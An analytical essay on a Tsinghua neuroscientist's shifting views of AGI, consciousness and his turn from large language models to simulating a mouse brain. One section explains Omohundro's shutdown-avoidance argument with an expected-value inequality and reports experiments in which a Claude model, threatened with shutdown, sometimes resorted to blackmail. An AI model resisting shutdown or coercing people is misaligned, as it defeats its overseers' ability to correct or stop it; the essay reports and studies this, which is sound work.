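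Even a secure date for early burials would only show when something narrower than consciousness had appeared. Burial may reflect beliefs about death or an ability to think about oneself, but a creature can feel pain without either. Liu called consciousness the essential difference between humans and animals, but Tononi and Koch think it far more likely that all mammals have some conscious experience, and they cite evidence of self-recognition in several orders. If other mammals are conscious, consciousness did not first emerge when human brains passed a critical volume.

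### Consciousness and loss of control

Liu called the idea of a conscious AI very frightening. Unlike a nuclear bomb, he said, it might develop a sense of self-preservation and escape human control. He also mentioned the many calls to stop training larger models, and suggested that some scientists may have glimpsed consciousness emerging in them. The best-known call of 2023 does not support this suggestion. In March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, which warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control but did not mention consciousness.

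Loss of control does not require consciousness either. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it usually cannot reach the goal once someone has switched it off. Suppose that a system will complete its task with probability p if it stays on and with a lower probability q if someone shuts it down, and that the chance of a shutdown is s. Preventing the shutdown is then worthwhile whenever

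s × (p − q) > c

where c is the cost of preventing it, measured on the same scale. With p at 0.9, q at zero and a one-in-ten chance of shutdown, the gain is 0.09. A chess program or a delivery robot could in principle make this calculation without feeling anything.

The argument requires a system that plans ahead, knows about the off switch and can act on that knowledge. Designers may also be able to change the system's incentive to interfere with the switch, for instance by making interference greatly set back its goal. But none of these conditions involves experience. Conversely, a conscious system need not care about survival. Under IIT, the idle grid would experience empty space without wishing to prolong the experience, and Liu now says that large models lack any inner drive.

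Liu was calmer when the interviewers asked whether AI might destroy humanity. He expected AI to surpass people so quickly that it would take no more interest in them than people take in ants, which most people don't go out of their way to step on. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier fear, because an AI that wanted to protect itself would take an interest in anyone able to switch it off. An indifferent AI could still harm people, just as builders destroy ants' nests without any hostility to ants.

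杨 and 安 (2026), in *AI意识探源*, describe experiments in which Anthropic's researchers put a Claude model under pressure, including by threatening to shut it down. The model sometimes broke the rules, for example by resorting to blackmail. When it did, an internal pattern that the researchers associate with desperation became much more active. They also found that altering such patterns changed the model's decisions. This suggests that the patterns do more than produce emotional language, but it does not show that the model felt desperate.

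The test is therefore evidence that self-protective behaviour can appear in a system that nobody has shown to be conscious. It is weaker evidence for Omohundro's explanation. Characters in the model's training text often lie and fight to survive when threatened, so the model may have been imitating them rather than working out that it needed to stay on. Researchers would have to vary the model's goal and its training text independently to separate the two explanations.

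## Why Liu turned from large models to a mouse brain

Liu's optimism in 2023 rested on speed as well as size. He told the Tencent Research Institute that evolution had searched for a direction for billions of years before it found upright walking, after which human brains grew quickly. He thought AI was searching in the same way and would speed up once it found its direction. He believed AGI might be only a moment away on the scale of history, because no obstacles remained.

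By July 2026 Liu had given up on the most obvious route, building large models on the transformer. China Newsweek reports that in recent years he struggled with parameter counts and considered this route, but found it "错得离谱" (wildly wrong). Only those words are quoted directly. He may have meant that the route was wrong for his laboratory or for the whole field, though his other criticisms suggest he meant the whole field. The reporter also writes that Liu has always believed AGI lies in the human brain and not in large models, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 interview.

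### The lecture of March 2025

Liu lectured at Tsinghua on 27 March 2025, roughly halfway between the two interviews. According to the advance notice, Tsinghua University's *What can psychology and brain science do for AI?* (2025), he counted transformers among the technologies "deeply inspired by brain and cognitive mechanisms". In the notice, the next step is AI based on precise neural models, which would reason and make decisions more efficiently. The notice contains no criticism of transformers, although Liu may have criticized them in the lecture.

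His department's mouse-imaging laboratory opened the following month. Such a facility takes months to plan, so the decision to work on mice almost certainly came before the lecture. Liu was probably already moving towards mice while he still regarded the transformer as a success for brain science, and he judged it more harshly later.

His belief that AI grows out of brain research has changed much less. In 2021, his laboratory at Tsinghua University already credited neuroscience on its web page with inspiring many recent advances in AI. This is fair for convolutional networks, the image networks his laboratory studied, whose design goes back to work on the visual cortex, but it overstates the role of neuroscience in the transformer. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 were working on translation and wanted a network that could process all the words of a sentence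 in parallel. They did not derive its "attention" mechanism from the psychological process of the same name.

Liu said in 2025 that the transformer was inspired by the brain. If he was right, he has since moved to a design that copies the brain more literally. But if the transformer, the most successful design in AI, owes little to the brain, that weakens the case for copying a mouse brain.

### What large models lack, according to Liu

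Liu's main objection is that intelligence needs a particular structure as well as enough parameters, and that the biological brain is the prototype of this structure. A mouse study from October 2026 suggests what might be missing. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained mice to work out a hidden rule from sounds, then changed the rule without warning, as China Central Television reported in *神经元新发现或将重塑人工智能*. They found with a two-photon microscope that a neuron's apical dendrite, the long branch at its top, carried the rule the mouse had inferred, while the cell body received the sound. A single cell could therefore compare the inferred rule with the sound. The brain strengthened the connections between cells only after the inferred rule had proved reliable.

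A unit in an ordinary artificial network is much simpler. The broadcaster suggests that adding the mechanism to AI could help it learn new rules from a few examples, but nobody has yet shown this. Using more units can make up for some of the difference. In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London reproduced the behaviour of a detailed model of one cortical neuron with an artificial network of five to eight layers. The mouse study therefore supports the claim that brains are efficient more strongly than the claim that large models cannot do what brains do.

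Liu also thinks large models have no inner desire to keep growing. He argues that people instinctively want to leave something of value behind because they die, whereas AI depends entirely on outside instructions and algorithms. In 2023 he had listed an unlimited lifespan among AI's advantages over people, because a genius like Einstein dies but engineers can replace a computer's broken parts. A mouse presumably doesn't think about its legacy either, so copying its brain might supply hunger, fear and curiosity, but not the motive Liu describes.

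Those simpler drives may matter more. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher, argues that the brain's secret is its reward functions rather than its architecture. Reward functions are the built-in signals that make some outcomes worth pursuing. If he is right, drive and structure are separate problems, and an engineer could solve one without the other.

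China Newsweek adds that models will reach limits in both ability and energy use as their data grow. The concern about energy is reasonable, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. But part of that efficiency comes from living cells, so a mouse brain simulated on conventional chips would lack it.

Finally, Liu expects the next breakthrough to come from interaction with the real world. In 2023 he had already named embodiment, which means giving AI a body and senses, as the next big research topic, and imagined an AI that could feel what the sea is like 1,000 metres down. At that time he wanted to give large models a body, but he now thinks biological networks are especially suited to interacting with the real world.

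### The argument from evolutionary time

The profile supports this last point by comparing dates. Speech is at most 500,000 years old and writing about 6,000, while the evolution of single cells into human beings took nearly 3.8 billion years. On this view, harder things take longer to evolve, so getting about in the world is a harder part of intelligence than language or mathematics.

Roboticists call a similar idea Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests long before they could see or move as well as a one-year-old. Evolution has had so long to refine seeing and walking that people do them without effort and underestimate how hard they are.

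But elapsed time is a crude measure of difficulty. There were no animals for roughly three billion of those 3.8 billion years, so there was no selection for legs or eyes. Language arose in a brain that could already hear, remember and imitate, so its 500,000 years cover only the last step. If less time meant less difficulty, the three million years from ape to human would be one of the easier stretches in the history of life. In 2023 Liu took the fact that this stretch was so short as a reason to expect AGI soon.

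### Many calculators

The calculation in Liu's calculator example was 32 × 56 × 83, which equals 148,736. He evidently thinks the many calculators in the puzzle would not be intelligent, since he sees no essential difference between them and today's AI, which he places at the level of "solving Olympiad problems".

GPT-3 performs about 350 billion multiplications and additions for every token it writes, two for each of its parameters, so "many calculators" is close to a literal description of a language model. But unlike a thousand calculators doing separate sums, a neural network feeds each result into later ones. Nor does the description show that the model lacks intelligence. No single neuron is intelligent, so the argument that a whole can't be intelligent if its parts aren't would also rule out intelligence in brains, along with emergence of any kind.

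The example works better as a claim about structure, in which quantity produces nothing new unless the parts are connected in the right way. This puts a strain on the 2023 interview, where Liu said that functions appear on their own once a model is large. His formula that size is necessary but not sufficient goes some way towards reconciling the two positions:

2023: size + knowledge → intelligence

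2026: size + structure + inner drive + contact with the world → intelligence

Liu still considers size necessary, but he no longer believes that everything else is nearly in place. In 2023 the other ingredient was text, which the internet had already supplied, so it made sense to call the rest engineering. Nobody knows how to fully supply the ingredients he added later. He has changed his mind about how far away AGI is, but this is easy to miss because the formula fits almost any list of further conditions.

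### Building a digital mouse brain

Liu's alternative is to simulate a mammal's brain. The neuron counts for the worm, fly and mouse come from China Newsweek, and the human count is the one used earlier to compare species.

| Animal | Neurons | Increase over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | 302 | |
| Fruit fly | about 150,000 | about 500 times |
| Mouse | about 74 million | about 490 times |
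| Human | 86 billion | about 1,160 times |

Liu wants to go straight to the mouse because its brain has 74 million neurons, about as many as present computing power can handle. An experimenter first replaces a piece of the mouse's skull with a glass window, which lasts three to six months. The mouse lives freely during this time, except when the team fixes it to a bench under a microscope for some recordings. Blood vessels then look black, and active neurons appear as flickering green dots. This method, calcium imaging, uses a fluorescent protein that glows when calcium flows into a firing neuron. The recordings are meant to form the biological basis of the digital brain, a new kind of network that Liu expects to differ completely from today's artificial ones.

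The hardest step is getting from recordings to a working network. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and a recording of their activity often doesn't show which. Recordings also cover very little of the brain. According to 魏 and 刘 (2026), in *1克！中国造微型“脑探测器”如何“读懂大脑”？*, another Tsinghua team has built a one-gram wireless microscope that records more than 8,500 neurons at once in a freely moving mouse, 25 times as many as earlier devices of its type. That is about one in 8,700 of the mouse's neurons. The recorded neurons are all in the cortex, near the surface, while many of the circuits for hunger, fear and sleep lie much deeper. A brain built only from such recordings would probably lack the inner drive that Liu finds missing in large models.

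A wiring diagram would help, but it is not enough either. China Newsweek describes the simulation of the worm as very complete, which overstates it. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but the diagram did not give the strength of each connection, so modellers have had to estimate it. In 2024, researchers at the Beijing Academy, Liu's institute, published a detailed worm model with a simulated body, but it covered only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons.

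The best benchmark for the mouse project is a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, described in Stanford's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (2025). The researchers recorded brain activity while mice watched film clips and trained an AI model on the data. The model could then predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to images. This is a success for the idea of a digital brain, but it came from training on large datasets, the approach Liu now finds inadequate. The twin also predicts the responses of only one brain region and does not have to find food or avoid a cat.

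In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, Wang proposes going beyond this kind of prediction with a platform that would combine a wiring diagram with the different types of neuron. The platform would learn to perform many cognitive tasks, and its combined score would measure its intelligence. Liu's project needs a test of this sort, because a digital mouse could match the recordings well without showing that mouse-like structure makes a network any more capable.

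The project would still depend on scale. If each mouse neuron has about 5,000 synapses, a full simulation needs some 370 billion connection strengths, about twice the number of parameters in GPT-3. A mouse brain is also far too small by Liu's own 2023 ranking of rats, monkeys and people. Even a perfect copy would need more than a thousand times as many neurons to match the number in a human brain.

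### Whether larger models become more like brains

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) tested whether enlarging a vision model makes it more brain-like. They trained over 600 models under controlled conditions and compared them with primates. As the models grew, their pattern of successes and mistakes in recognising objects kept moving closer to that of primates, but the match between their internal activity and recordings from visual areas of the brain levelled off. This held across different architectures and training sets. The result favours Liu's turn from large models to mice, because he would have less reason for it if size alone kept making models more brain-like.

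Evidence from language supports him less. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (Raugel, d'Ascoli et al., 2025) compared 22 language models with the brain signals of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers best matched the brain's early responses to a word, and deeper layers matched later ones. This shared order depended on the model's size and on how much preceding text it received. It appeared in transformers and also in recurrent networks, which read one word after another, so size and context mattered more for it than the choice between the two designs.

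Both studies rely on predicting brain activity from a model's activity. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by re-examining three well-known datasets. Earlier researchers had shuffled the recordings before splitting them into data for fitting and data for testing. Because brain activity changes slowly, each test moment closely resembled moments just before or after it in the fitting data. A trivial measure of closeness in time therefore predicted brain activity better than language models did. Once this fault was removed, the length and position of sentences, together with fixed representations of individual words, explained most of the models' remaining success on the main dataset. A high score alone is thus weak evidence that a model and a brain work in the same way, although the critique does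 not refute the later studies.

Resembling the brain may also be the wrong goal. Liu recalled that Geoffrey Hinton's early critics compared neural networks to building an aeroplane by copying feathers, when engineers needed only aerodynamics. Liu thinks Hinton proved that imitation was the right approach. But Hinton's networks learn by backpropagation, which sends errors backwards through the layers, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains do anything like it. Hinton's success is therefore at least as good an argument for borrowing selectively from the brain as for copying it.

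### Open problems and robots

The remark about Olympiad problems is out of date. An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in an hour or two. In 2026 AI also contributed to proofs of problems that no mathematician had solved. AI's abilities may still reach a limit, but there is little sign of one in mathematics.

These proofs count less against the argument from evolutionary time, because mathematics is even younger than writing and so, on Liu's reasoning, should be among the first things machines master. Robots are a better test of the argument. Engineers have used general-purpose language models to direct them, for instance to turn a spoken request into steps the robot can carry out.

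This is more than one would expect from Liu's picture of many calculators. But large models beat most people at Olympiad problems, while no robot yet copes with an unfamiliar kitchen as well as an ordinary person does. That gap fits Liu's ranking of what is hard. He also claims that closing it takes a biological network, but there is no comparable evidence for this because no digital mouse has attempted such tasks.

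### Liu and other Chinese researchers

Liu is one of several prominent researchers in China who want an alternative to ever larger models. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, argued in an interview that China should not simply follow the American focus on data and computing power (Yuan, 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*). The institute's brochure describes its approach as "small data, big task", in which values, not data, drive the system (北京通用人工智能研究院, 2026). Zhu shares Liu's concern with inner motives, but hopes to supply them by giving an agent knowledge, values and rules of conduct, without drawing on a mouse brain.

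Li Guoqi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences still works with large models but has changed their neurons. He objects that ordinary models reduce each neuron to a point and compensate by using enormous numbers of them, which takes a lot of energy. As Zhao (2026) reports in *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索*, his team built richer, brain-like neurons into language models of 7 and 76 billion parameters and trained them on 512 Chinese-made chips. The models handle very long texts many times more efficiently than ordinary ones. Li's approach is easier to assess than Liu's because his models do the same work as ordinary ones, so anyone can compare their efficiency.

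Liu's view contrasts most sharply with that of Huang Tiejun, the Beijing Academy's chairman. Huang believes that the path to AGI has been found, as the title of Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* puts it. Like Liu, he holds that structure determines function, but for him the transformer is that structure, and he compares its role to that of DNA. He thinks intelligence then develops through interaction with the surroundings, and he counts text prediction as interaction because the model makes an attempt, gets it wrong and adjusts. Liu and Huang agree that size isn't enough without a structure and an environment, but they disagree about whether a transformer and a vast quantity of text are good enough.
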